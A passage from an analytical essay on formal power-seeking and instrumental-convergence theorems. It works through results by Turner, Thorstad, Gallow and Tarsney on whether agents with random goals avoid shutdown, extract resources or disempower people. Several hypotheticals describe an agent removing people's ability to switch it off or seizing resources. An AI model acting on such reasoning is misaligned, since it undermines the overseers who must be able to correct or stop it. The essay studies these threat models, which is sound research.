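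Tied entries count for neither side, and the two sides may be equal. So if two regions are exact copies of each other, each does better than the other for "most" distributions. If one region contains a copy of the other plus something that is uniquely best for some goal, then at least one list has a strict majority for the larger region. The theorem doesn't give the size of that majority, so a list that splits 51 to 49 satisfies it, as does one that splits 99 to 1.

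The lists also give equal weight to every permutation of the rewards, however likely it is. Turner and colleagues point this out, and add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The count becomes a claim about probability if the rewards of different states are independent draws from the same distribution. Permuting the states then leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so the list has only one entry, and the theorem implies that the larger region is at least as likely as the smaller one to contain an optimal policy. With two options, this amounts to Tarsney's weak grade, which a 50–50 tie satisfies.

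Finally, the theorem compares two regions at a time. A region might do better than each of two rivals for most permutations without doing better than both at once for most permutations, because the two majorities may contain different permutations. The shutdown result avoids this problem by comparing the shutdown state with all the alternatives together.

### From a majority to a percentage

To get a percentage, we have to count outcomes. Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down or continue to any of k other end states, all of which it can reach with certainty. Suppose also that the rewards of all k + 1 end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(k + 1).

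| Other end states (k) | Shutdown is best | Going on is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The agent's first choice is between two actions, so the chance baseline for going on is 50% in every row. One other end state gives no convergence, three give strong convergence, and 999 make going on nearly certain. The theorem about "most" reward functions holds in all four cases. The arithmetic is the same as in *Take or Wait*.

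These figures depend on how much the agent values future rewards, which is set by its discount factor γ. Suppose the agent must spend one step in a lobby before it can reach any of the k end states other than shutdown, and each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that entering the lobby is better than shutting down is (1 − γ)/2 + γk/(k + 1). With k = 999, this is about 95% when γ is 0.9 and 75% when γ is 0.5. It approaches 50% as γ approaches 0, because an agent that cares only about the next step compares only the rewards of the shutdown state and the lobby.

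The figures also depend on how many ways there are to give up the remaining options. Turner's post describes a position in noughts and crosses with six possible moves. Five of them end the game at once, and the sixth leads to a choice of five further outcomes. If a patient agent's rewards for the ten outcomes are random, the move that prolongs the game is best 50% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An agent picking a move at random would prolong the game about 17% of the time, so 50% is three times the chance rate but still no more likely than not. The example, which is meant to illustrate the theory, therefore shows weak convergence without strong convergence.

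### Ratios, and agents that don't optimise

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that a million different swaps guarantee a stronger tendency than a single swap, answering a question Turner and colleagues had raised. They consider a decision rule with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, and two sets of outcomes, A and B. The rule is *retargetable* from A to B in n ways if there are n permutations that each turn any setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. The new settings must all be permissible, and different permutations must never produce the same one, even from different starting settings. Then, among all the permutations of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A, so at least n/(n + 1) of them make B at least as likely as A.

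In the hallway example, the cupboard can swap rewards with the kitchen or the library, so n is 2 and the guaranteed share is two thirds. With 999 other end states, the share is 99.9%, as in the table above. This result holds even if the rewards aren't independent. But to read the share as a probability, we must still assume that every permutation of the rewards is equally likely.

The decision rule doesn't have to maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a position in which Pac-Man either dies to a ghost at once or escapes and ends up with a cherry or an apple. They assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in all six orders and apply four rules. One rule picks the outcome with the highest utility, and another picks the one with the lowest. *Boltzmann* choice picks each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. A *satisficer*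 picks at random among outcomes that are good enough, here those worth at least 3. The last column below shows the average of Turner and Tadepalli's figures over the six orders.

| Rule | Orders where escape is likelier | Ties | Orders where death is likelier | Average chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
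| Satisficer | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |

Turner and Tadepalli write that escape is strictly more likely than death in two thirds of the orders under every rule. But by their own figures for the satisficer, escape is strictly more likely in only two of the six orders, and the two outcomes are equally likely in the other four. The ratio still holds because death is never more likely than escape.

The averages agree because these rules respond only to an outcome's utility. Over the six orders, each outcome has each utility equally often, so each occurs a third of the time. Two of the three outcomes involve escaping, so the average chance of escape is two thirds, the same as when picking an outcome at random. Turner and Tadepalli prove the ratio for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options.

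This generality makes the theorem less useful as evidence for instrumental convergence. An agent that minimises its own utility usually avoids the ghost because more of the possible outcomes lie in the other direction, not because survival helps it achieve its goals. The same is true of an agent that ignores its utility. The two-thirds majority reflects the number of outcomes on each side, and would be the same if the agent had no use for power.

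The result also depends on whether the rewards belong to actions or to outcomes. The video game Montezuma's Revenge begins with the player at the top of a ladder and five possible actions, one of which is to climb down. If each action has its own reward and the agent picks the highest, the theorem gives a ratio of at least four to one against climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli then suppose that every other action is fatal. An agent that chooses by the rewards of actions now tends to get the player killed, while one that chooses by the rewards of final outcomes tends to keep the player alive. Turner and Tadepalli say the first kind of agent seems less worrying but also less useful.

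Some decision rules are not retargetable, such as one that always takes the same action. Another example is DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, which never learns to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, whatever the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and will therefore produce agents with stronger tendencies to seek power. The earlier theorems equated an agent's goal with its reward function, which Turner later called unrealistic.

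### Taking resources

Turner's theorems concern options in general and don't represent resources separately. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, had already modelled resources directly. They divide the universe into regions, and at each step the agent distributes its resources among them. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its actions may consume resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the strategy with the highest total.

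Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to one region, such as the one where people live, every optimal strategy extracts resources from it when two conditions hold. The extraction must return whatever resources it uses, as solar panels return the energy used to make them, and the new resources must let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any from that region. An agent that does care about the region still extracts the resources whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

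They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of m bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. If the agent is indifferent to one region and the other regions contain at least m zeros, every optimal strategy destroys all the bits in that region, or all but one. The agent also sets almost all the bits in the regions it values to 1 or destroys them for energy, regardless of what anyone living there would prefer.

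These conclusions depend on the strong assumptions that the agent can find the best possible strategy, that it stands outside the world it acts on, and that its total value is the sum of its values for each region. Extraction must also yield more resources than it uses, and the coffee robot's attempt to buy the building would fail this test. The model has no probability distribution over goals, so it doesn't establish that a majority of any size leads to power-seeking. It shows only what follows if an agent cares little about a region and can make a net gain from its resources.

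Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a superintelligent machine could easily gain from taking the Earth's resources. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. They add that such a machine would trade with people only while it gained more from trade than from force. This is plausible for a machine powerful enough to take what it likes easily, but the theorems assume that power and don't show how an agent would get it.

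### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI systems will seek power, since in most real tasks an agent can't observe all the relevant information, and learned policies are rarely optimal. They also say no one yet understands formally when seeking POWER would disempower other agents.

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues are *premise shifting*. An argument for catastrophe requires that agents be likely to pursue their goals in catastrophic ways, but Turner and colleagues argue only that agents would probably avoid shutdown. As Thorstad points out, this claim usually comes later in the argument, as a reply to anyone who thinks we could switch off a system that was trying to disempower us. It gives us no reason to expect a system to try to disempower us.

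Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad considers two arguments for this conjecture and finds both inadequate. The first is that agents might seize resources to keep their options open. But disempowering people could also close off options, as Gallow argued, and an agent could value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that agents seeking POWER are already dangerous. But POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

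A defender of the theorems can narrow this gap. If people have a 1% chance of switching the robot off at each step, the chance that it is still on after 1,000 steps is about 0.004%. Over an unlimited future, it will spend almost all its time switched off unless it can remove that risk. So if it cares about its average reward over that future and prefers every other state to being off, it has a reason to end people's ability, or their wish, to switch it off. It might do that by taking power from them, but it might also move out of reach or become too useful to switch off.

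More importantly, the mathematics applies to more than shutdown. Let A be the outcomes in which people keep control of their future, and B those in which they lose it to the agent. If the agent can bring about any of these outcomes, and B contains n separate copies of A, then at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations of its goals make B at least as likely as A. This would be a direct argument about disempowerment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems don't depend on shutdown either, since they are about taking resources from places where people might live.

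These replies show that the theorems could support catastrophic pursuit, but only with a further premise about how many outcomes require disempowering people. Suppose a patient agent can choose among 1,000 end states, one of which is shutdown, and each is equally likely to be the best. It avoids shutdown with a probability of 99.9%. If 10 of the other end states require disempowering humanity, the probability of catastrophic pursuit is 1%, and if 900 of them do, it is 90%. In his post, Turner writes of "the relatively smaller part of future in which it cooperates with humans", which assumes that the second case is closer to the truth. Neither he nor his co-authors prove this, so Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish catastrophic pursuit. The missing premise also has to specify what counts as one outcome because, as Thorstad goes on to argue, we could replace the single shutdown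 state with a large number of harmless ones.

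## Does the majority depend on how goals and outcomes are counted?

Suppose a robot can end up in any of four states. In one it is switched off and harmless, and in the other three it is running. If the values it gives the four states are independent draws from the same distribution, being off has the highest value 25% of the time. Now suppose the off state is replaced with a standby mode in which an internal counter stops at a number from 1 to 9, which the robot chooses. There are now nine harmless states and three others. If all twelve values are independent, a harmless state has the highest value 75% of the time. But if the robot doesn't care about the number, the nine harmless states share a single value, and the probability returns to 25%.

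The share of goals that favour standby goes from a minority to a large majority and back, even though standby is equally harmless whatever number the counter shows and the three alternatives never change.

### No majority without a measure

In the four-state example, a goal is a list of four numbers. Infinitely many lists rank the off state first, and infinitely many rank another state first, so we can't tell which kind is more common by counting them. "Most goals" has no meaning until we choose a probability distribution over goals. Counting permutations of a single list, as the power-seeking theorems do, gives a finite number, but it depends on how many entries the list has.

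When people have no information, they often rely on the *principle of indifference*, which gives alternatives equal probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. Keynes, who named it in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), imagined someone who knows nothing about the size of countries. Under the principle, this person should think a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, as likely to live in Ireland as in France, and as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. These can't all be right. Keynes proposed applying the principle only to alternatives that we can't split into further alternatives of the same kind. The robot's end states don't meet this condition, because almost any description of a state covers many more detailed ones.

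Choosing a scale causes a similar problem. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. The chance that a cube is no more than 1 centimetre wide is 1/2 if we treat all edge lengths as equally likely, but 1/8 if we treat all volumes as equally likely. The scale matters for choices between gambles, which depend on the size of the values as well as their order. It doesn't affect the robot's 25%, which holds whenever the four values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

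Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, argues that every claim about "most" goals or plans contains an assumption about how an AI system chooses. He is responding to Rob Bensinger's claim that the danger lies in hard tasks themselves. Bensinger imagined picking a random plan from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and keeping it only if it would achieve something like a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He said that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone. Turner replies that weighting plans by length is already a claim about which plans an AI system will produce. For example, a system averse to lying will choose different plans from one that hates people.

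A commenter on Turner's post defended counting with an analogy. If a sliding door joins two equal containers of gas, a person closing it won't trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. A good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are so lopsided, even though a device that tracked the particles and moved the door fast enough could produce one. The commenter left open whether AI resembles the gas.

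Counting arrangements works for the gas because collisions keep mixing the particles, and because uneven arrangements are so rare that any ordinary way of weighting the arrangements gives nearly the same answer. A count of goals would be similarly trustworthy if it changed little under different reasonable distributions over goals.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the problem of splitting outcomes to object to the power-seeking theorems. In one of the environments that Turner and colleagues use, an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down permanently. The rooms offer more possibilities than the single shutdown state, so for "most" reward functions, in the technical sense, entering a room is at least as good as shutting down. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can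 never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem that implied a preference for the rooms over shutdown then implies a preference for Dreamland over the rooms. Thorstad says this leaves Turner and colleagues with two options, both of which have serious drawbacks.

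They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. But then the threat they identified is easy to remedy by telling artificial agents about Dreamland. Thorstad thinks an argument for existential risk should identify *durable* threats, meaning ones that people can't easily fix.

Alternatively, they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly, so Dreamland would attract it little more than shutdown does. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer. But he says that if the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, we can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

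The first option helps less than it seems to. Thorstad stipulates that agents can't leave Dreamland or affect anything outside it, but a real machine that counts sheep needs electricity and may have reasons to protect its supply. Someone would have to build a Dreamland that is actually sealed off. The second option is more natural. It would explain why the robot's figure should be 25% and not 75%, and it also changes what anyone can prove by counting.

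### What similar values cost each side

If similar outcomes should have similar values, it matters how different the robot's other three states are. Suppose that in one it fills the world with paperclips, in another with staples, and in the third with drawing pins. A robot that cares about paperclips will value these states very differently, but one that cares only whether any forests remain will value them all the same.

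| Nine harmless states | Three other states | A harmless state is best |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values | Independent values | 75% |
| One shared value | Independent values | 25% |
| Independent values | One shared value | 90% |
| One shared value | One shared value | 50% |

When the values of the harmless states are partly correlated, the figure falls between these extremes. Suppose every value follows the same normal distribution and the three other values are independent. One of the harmless states is then the best about 58% of the time if the correlation between them is 0.5, and about 38% of the time if it is 0.9. So anyone who defends the theorems by using similarity to dismiss Dreamland must also show that the outcomes power makes available differ in ways the agent cares about. Otherwise, the 999 other end states that made avoiding shutdown nearly certain might count as only a handful.

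Thorstad gives a human example of the same problem. Someone who can help an old lady cross the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. With these four options, three quarters of the permuted values favour a crime, and each further crime we list increases that share. But listing more crimes does little to increase the chance that the person will commit one.

The reply also creates a problem for Gallow, whose calculations assume that the agent's values for different worlds are independent. His result about pairs of acts can still hold if the values are correlated, provided their joint distribution is symmetric around the average. Random goals are then still as likely to favour A over B as B over A. But his minimum probability for each act no longer holds. Suppose three acts lead to worlds with 0, 50 and 100 paperclips, and the agent's value either rises or falls in proportion to the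 number of paperclips. Gallow's minimum for each of three acts is 25%, but the middle act is never the best.

The bias towards predictable acts also weakens when an agent values different outcomes similarly. If the agent values all the outcomes of a gamble almost identically, the gamble is effectively certain. For example, improving its own cognition may leave an agent very unsure which factory it will build, but almost sure that it will end up with more paperclips. If the agent cares only about paperclips, its uncertainty about factories doesn't matter.

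When outcomes lie along a scale, power can be much more attractive if similar outcomes have similar values than if their values are independent. Suppose a robot can set a room anywhere between 19 and 21 degrees, or first pick up a better heating and cooling unit, with no drawback, and set it anywhere between 10 and 30. A robot that wants the room as hot as possible will pick up the unit, and so will one that wants it as cold as possible. Only robots whose preferred temperature is between 19 and 21 degrees have no use for it.

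Similarity therefore removes the majority for Dreamland, may shrink the majority against shutdown, and can create a majority for acquiring tools. Rejecting independence doesn't favour either side until we specify which outcomes the agent treats as similar.

### Results, actions and whole histories

We also have to decide whether a goal can be about how the agent reaches a result. Gallow adapts two terms from the statistician Leonard Savage. A decision is *small world* if at least one world could result from either of two different acts. In a *grand world* decision, no world could result from two different acts, because the description of each world includes enough about what the agent did to tell the acts apart.

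Suppose that for each possible world there is an act certain to bring it about, and that one uncertain act might bring about any of them. If the worlds are small, no goal makes the uncertain act better than all the certain ones, because one of the certain acts brings about the agent's favourite world. If the worlds are grand, the agent may prefer not knowing what will happen, and so choose the uncertain act.

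Gallow thinks real decisions are grand-world ones. An agent whose main desire is to calculate the digits of π might stop calculating to put people's atoms to another use, but it might instead prefer to keep calculating. A model in which only results matter rules out that preference from the start. Gallow notes that many formal studies, including those by Turner and colleagues and by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, begin with small worlds.

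How goals and outcomes are counted can greatly change the answer. Suppose a robot sends eleven commands. The first either permanently disconnects its motors or leaves them connected. Each of the next ten is "left", "middle" or "right", and moves the robot to that position if the motors are connected. Otherwise, the robot stays where it started. The table shows how often disconnecting is best when each distinct thing the goal rates has its own independent value.

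| What the goal rates | Possibilities after disconnecting | Possibilities after staying connected | Disconnecting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final position | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Every position along the way | 1 | 59,049 | 0.002% |
| Every position and every command | 59,049 | 59,049 | 50% |

Turner has shown that the results of his own theorems depend on what the goals are about. In a predictable environment, the tendency to keep options open is moderate for goals about states, extremely strong for goals about the agent's full history of observations, and absent for goals about its full history of observations and actions. In the last case, every first action leads to the same number of possible histories, so an agent with a random goal would act much as if it were choosing actions at random.

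The 50% figure depends on the robot being able to send commands after its motors stop working, and on its caring which ones it sends. If disconnecting also switched off the robot's computer, it could send no further commands, so only one history would begin with disconnecting and the tendency to stay connected would return in full. The disappearance of that tendency is therefore more relevant to gaining resources than to avoiding shutdown. An agent with few resources, unlike one that has been shut down, can usually take as many different actions as an agent with many, although its actions achieve less.

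Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used goals over histories to respond to *coherence arguments*, according to which an agent does best, whatever it cares about, by giving things consistent numerical values and maximising their expected total. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* reports his observation that any behaviour fits this description, because the agent might rate the history it produced above every other. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. Shah's observation shows that a rational agent need not seek power, but not how many agents do, so a defender of instrumental convergence can accept it and still claim that most agents seek power.

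### Weighting goals by simplicity

A machine could not plausibly have a goal that gives an unrelated value to every history. An agent that receives 300 yes-or-no signals could observe 2^300 different histories, or about 2 × 10^90. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store a separate value for each. Any agent that someone can build must have a goal with a much shorter description, which relates the values of many histories to one another.

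GreaterWrong's wiki entry defines a class of strategies as convergent if it contains the best strategies for most "compactly describable goals", with goals written in an imagined simple language. One way to make this exact is to weight each goal in proportion to 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest description. A goal that takes ten more bits to describe then has about a thousandth of the weight.

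This weighting solves the problem with the counter. Specifying which of nine numbers the robot wants takes about 3.2 extra bits, which divides the goal's weight by nine. The nine goals that each name a number therefore weigh about as much together as one goal that names only standby. If that goal is as easy to describe as a goal for each of the other three states, the robot prefers standby about 25% of the time, and making Dreamland larger won't lead more agents to choose it.

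The proof by relabelling no longer guarantees a majority if simpler goals get more weight. Take a goal that favours shutdown. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of any of 999 other states produces 999 new goals that favour continuing to operate. But specifying which swap was made takes about ten bits, so each new goal may have only a thousandth of the original's weight, and all 999 together may weigh no more than the original.

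The wiki entry relies instead on the content of simple goals, such as making paperclips, making diamonds, or keeping a button pressed for as long as possible. A plan for a goal like these can usually achieve a little more by using one more joule of energy. The entry accepts that some agents with both a limited task and a penalty for their impact on the world would take only the resources they need, but it claims that most goals written in a simple language wouldn't have both properties. This is plausible, since each property makes the description longer. It is still a judgement about what a typical short goal looks like, and the entry presents its figure of at least 90% as an intuition.

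The figures also depend on the language used to describe goals. If each of the robot's four states takes two bits to name as a goal, the off state has 25% of the weight. If "off" takes one bit and the others take three each, it has about 57%. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, but ten bits is enough to change a goal's weight a thousandfold. The physical argument supports excluding impossibly complicated goals, but it doesn't determine how much weight each simple goal should get. For real systems, that depends on how developers train them.

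### The chance baseline moves too

Weak convergence compares an action's probability with 1/n, where n is the number of actions, and that number depends on how we list them. In the four-state example, the robot ends up running 75% of the time. If we describe its choice as "switch off" or "keep running", the baseline for running is 50%, so the example shows weak convergence. If we instead count the four end states as separate actions, three of them involve running, so the baseline is 75% and the example no longer shows weak convergence, even though the robot and its goals are the same.

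*Take or Wait* has the same feature. Waiting on the first day has a probability of 90%. The baseline is 50% if we count two options, "take" and "wait", but 90% if we count the ten plans, because nine of them begin with waiting. Gallow's bias towards having more choices later is therefore a bias only relative to the list of two options. His bias towards predictable acts is different, because it makes some single acts more likely than others on the same list.

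The GreaterWrong entry avoids having to count actions by sorting all strategies into two classes, those that do a certain thing and those that don't. This sets the baseline at 50%, but the result then depends on how broadly the first class is described.

In some settings, such as chess, the rules determine the list of possible actions. An AI system that acts by writing text or computer code has no such list. It can phrase the same request in thousands of ways, and counting each as a separate action would make the baseline probability of any one of them tiny. Strong convergence doesn't depend on how we list the actions, because 75% is more likely than not under any list, but it still depends on the distribution over goals that produced the 75%.

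## Can options be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals?

Every percentage so far depends on a distribution over goals, and more than one distribution is reasonable. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney looks for conclusions that hold under a wide range of distributions. He defines power by what an agent could bring about, whatever it wants, and asks whether an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose whichever of two options gives it more power. For some pairs of options it will. But any ranking that covers every pair will include pairs where the agent doesn't tend to choose the higher-ranked option, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals will sometimes have no basis for a prediction.

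### Lotteries within reach

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a *decision tree*. The tree branches wherever the agent chooses or chance intervenes, and each path ends in one of a finite number of final outcomes. Any plan gives each outcome a probability, and this assignment of probabilities is called a *lottery*. The agent can randomise between plans, so if it can reach two lotteries, it can reach any mixture of them. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can reach a larger set of lotteries.

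The agent's final goals are a utility function that gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. Tarsney counts the function as randomly generated if the distribution it comes from meets three conditions:

- *Symmetric*: relabelling the outcomes leaves the distribution unchanged, so the observer has no reason to think the agent values one outcome more than another.
- *Regular*: every region of possible utility functions that has some volume has some probability, so the observer doesn't rule out any kind of goal.
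- *Almost surely non-uniform*: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent would in effect have no goals.

A *random agent* has a utility function of this kind, maximises expected utility, and chooses at random between tied options. Tarsney also assumes that the agent is certain its utilities won't change. This sets aside the dispute, raised in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, about whether rational agents must keep their goals.

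These conditions overlap with Gallow's, but neither set implies the other. Gallow allows the observer to expect the agent to care more intensely about some worlds than others, which Tarsney's symmetry condition rules out. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent, or to be as likely to fall a given amount above the average as below it.

Without that last requirement, Gallow's result that random desires are equally likely to favour either of two acts no longer holds. Suppose the coffee robot could end up in any of four rooms. It dislikes one of them, with each room equally likely to be the one, and likes the other three equally. It can go to the kitchen for certain or toss a coin between the library and the office. The kitchen is better if the robot dislikes the library or the office, which has a probability of 1/2. The coin toss is better if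 it dislikes the kitchen, which has a probability of 1/4. Otherwise the options tie. If the robot breaks ties at random, it goes to the kitchen 62.5% of the time. If it liked only one room and disliked the other three equally, the figure would be 37.5%.

However, allowing values to be correlated doesn't solve the problem of similar outcomes, because symmetry treats every pair of outcomes alike. If the values of two harmless counter readings are correlated, the values of a counter reading and a world full of paperclips must be equally correlated.

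### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney uses three grades to describe how likely a random agent is to choose the more powerful of two options. Under the weak grade, the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other option. Under the strict grade it is more likely to, and under the absolute grade it is certain to. Each grade must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney applies the grades to four definitions of "more powerful".

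Under *inclusion*, one position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Suppose one door leads only to the kitchen, and another leads to a hall from which the robot can go to the kitchen or the library. A robot that prefers the library takes the door to the hall. A robot that prefers the kitchen can use either door, so it picks one at random. If the robot never values the two rooms equally, symmetry makes each preference 50% likely, so the robot takes the door to the hall 75% of the time.

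The general proof works the same way. Some utility functions rate one of the larger set's extra lotteries above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different functions do too, so regularity guarantees that such functions have nonzero probability. No function rates anything in the smaller set above everything in the larger one. Inclusion therefore meets Tarsney's strict grade but not his absolute grade, because some agents gain nothing from the extra lotteries and may choose either option.

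*Interiority* requires the more powerful position to extend the other's lotteries in every direction. Suppose the robot can set the probability that a cup ends up full anywhere between 40% and 60%, and a better arm would widen the range to between 30% and 70%. The arm raises the robot's best chance of getting what it wants from 60% to 70%, whether it wants the cup full or empty. Every robot that cares about the cup therefore chooses the arm, so interiority reaches Tarsney's absolute grade. In general, the stronger position lets the agent start from its best lottery in the weaker position and move a little more probability from an outcome it values less to one it values more.

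Interiority is a very demanding standard. If the weaker position lets the agent rule out even one outcome, the stronger position can't extend the weaker one's options in every direction, because no probability is lower than zero. The door to the hall doesn't meet the standard because the other door already guarantees the kitchen, which rules out every other outcome.

Under both definitions, the more powerful position must offer every lottery that the other one offers. Under *permuted inclusion*, it only has to offer a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and at least one more lottery. This applies the idea behind Turner's theorems to lotteries over final outcomes. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries as to prefer its relabelled copy, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive. Permuted inclusion therefore reaches Tarsney's weak grade.

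It doesn't reach his strict grade, as he shows with an example that has three outcomes, which we can treat as rooms. The first option sends the robot to the kitchen with probability 1/2, the library with probability 1/3 and the office with probability 1/6. The second lets it choose between two lotteries over the same rooms, in the same order: (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the kitchen and the library turns the first option's lottery into one of the second's, so the second option is more powerful. But the office has a probability of 1/6 in every lottery, so the robot's choice depends only on whether it prefers the kitchen or the library. If it prefers the kitchen, it picks the first option, and if it prefers the library, it picks the second. It is equally likely to prefer either room, so it is equally likely to pick either option, even though the second has an extra lottery.

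*Permuted interiority* requires the more powerful position to offer a relabelled copy of all the other's lotteries, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction. Suppose a strong robot can go to the library or the office for certain, but its best chance of reaching the kitchen is 50%, with a 25% chance of ending up in each of the other rooms. A weak robot has only one lottery, with a 60% chance of the kitchen and 20% for each of the other rooms. If we swap the kitchen and the library in that lottery, the strong robot can match it and can also shift the probabilities in any direction. A robot that wants only to reach the kitchen still prefers the weak position. But only a third of random agents like the kitchen best, and all the others prefer the strong position, so at least two thirds choose it. Tarsney proves that permuted interiority is enough for his strict grade whenever there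 are at least three outcomes.

| Definition | The more powerful position offers | Highest grade | Chosen in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The same lotteries and at least one more | Strict | 75% |
| Interiority | The same lotteries, extended in every direction | Absolute | 100% |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy and at least one more | Weak | 50% |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, extended in every direction | Strict | At least 67% |

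Tarsney's example of why permuted interiority isn't absolute doesn't fit his definition. He compares a choice between two certain outcomes with an even gamble over two others. The definition requires one position to extend the other's options in every direction, which a position offering only mixtures of two of the four outcomes can't do. His conclusion is still correct, as the example of the robot that wants to reach the kitchen shows.

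The permuted definitions rank more pairs of options, but they also rely more heavily on symmetry, which can produce odd rankings. In Thorstad's Dreamland example, if every way of counting sheep is a separate outcome, permuted inclusion ranks an agent sealed inside a large Dreamland as more powerful than one in an ordinary room. Plain inclusion avoids this by ranking neither above the other, since each offers outcomes that the other lacks, but it then doesn't predict which the agent will choose.

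### Survival, information and resources

Gallow objected that power is trivially useful if we define it as something that always helps. Tarsney accepts that his results on inclusion and interiority are elementary, but argues that they explain why several goals on Bostrom's list are convergent.

A destroyed agent can't act, so only one lottery over the future remains. If the agent survives, it could presumably produce the same lottery by doing nothing, and others by acting. Survival then offers more power by inclusion, and usually by interiority too. This assumes that an agent that survives but does nothing leaves the world exactly as its destruction would. But its owners might replace a destroyed machine and keep an idle one. A capable agent might be able to make up for such differences. But if outcomes include whether the agent survived, as Gallow thinks they should, no plan that keeps it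 alive can produce the lottery that follows its death, so inclusion doesn't rank survival above death.

Information can also widen an agent's choices. Suppose one of two corridors is blocked, and the robot doesn't know which. Whichever it picks, it has a 50% chance of delivering the coffee. If it looks first, it can ensure that the coffee arrives, ensure that it doesn't, or choose any probability in between. So every robot that cares about the result will look. More generally, an agent that has learned something can still do what it would have done without knowing it. Tarsney connects this to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off.

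This reasoning assumes that gathering information uses no resources and has no side effects. If the robot's owner dislikes seeing it look down corridors and switches it off, looking has removed some of its options. Gallow, by contrast, thought that an agent might leave more to chance by improving its own cognition. The two views differ mainly because Tarsney lets the agent reach the same outcomes with or without the new knowledge. If outcomes are defined to include how the agent made its choice, an agent that ignores what it has learned no longer gets exactly the outcome it would have had without learning it.

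Tarsney admits that treating general resources such as money, energy and computing power as offering more power by interiority takes "quite a bit of idealization", because they do so only if they help with every possible goal. The heating and cooling unit from the earlier example fails this test because it helps a robot whose goal is a very hot or very cold room, but not one whose goal is a room at 20 degrees. The unit does offer more power by inclusion, since a robot that has it can still choose any temperature it could before. Robots are therefore more likely than not to pick it up, but not certain to.

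### Options that no ranking can settle

Tarsney notes that nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities that the alternatives leave open, so inclusion and interiority rarely if ever rank an agent's actual options. Even the permuted definitions leave many pairs unranked. He also proves that no measure can both give every position a power score and predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose.

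His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With *Remove*, the agent rules out one of them, and the other three become equally likely. With *Boost*, it raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table gives the agent's highest expected utility if it values the outcomes it likes at 1 and the rest at 0.

| The agent likes | Remove | Boost |
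|---|---|---|
| Three of the four outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Two of the four outcomes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One of the four outcomes | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes three of the four outcomes is easy to please and only needs to avoid the fourth, so it chooses Remove. An agent that likes only one outcome is hard to please and chooses Boost. Suppose an observer is almost sure that the agent is easy to please but has no idea which outcome it dislikes. The observer's beliefs meet the symmetry condition, and the observer should be almost sure that the agent will choose Remove. Another observer, who is almost sure that the agent is hard to please but has no idea which outcome it likes, also meets the condition and should expect the agent to choose Boost. Neither observer has to rule anything out completely, so both can also satisfy regularity.

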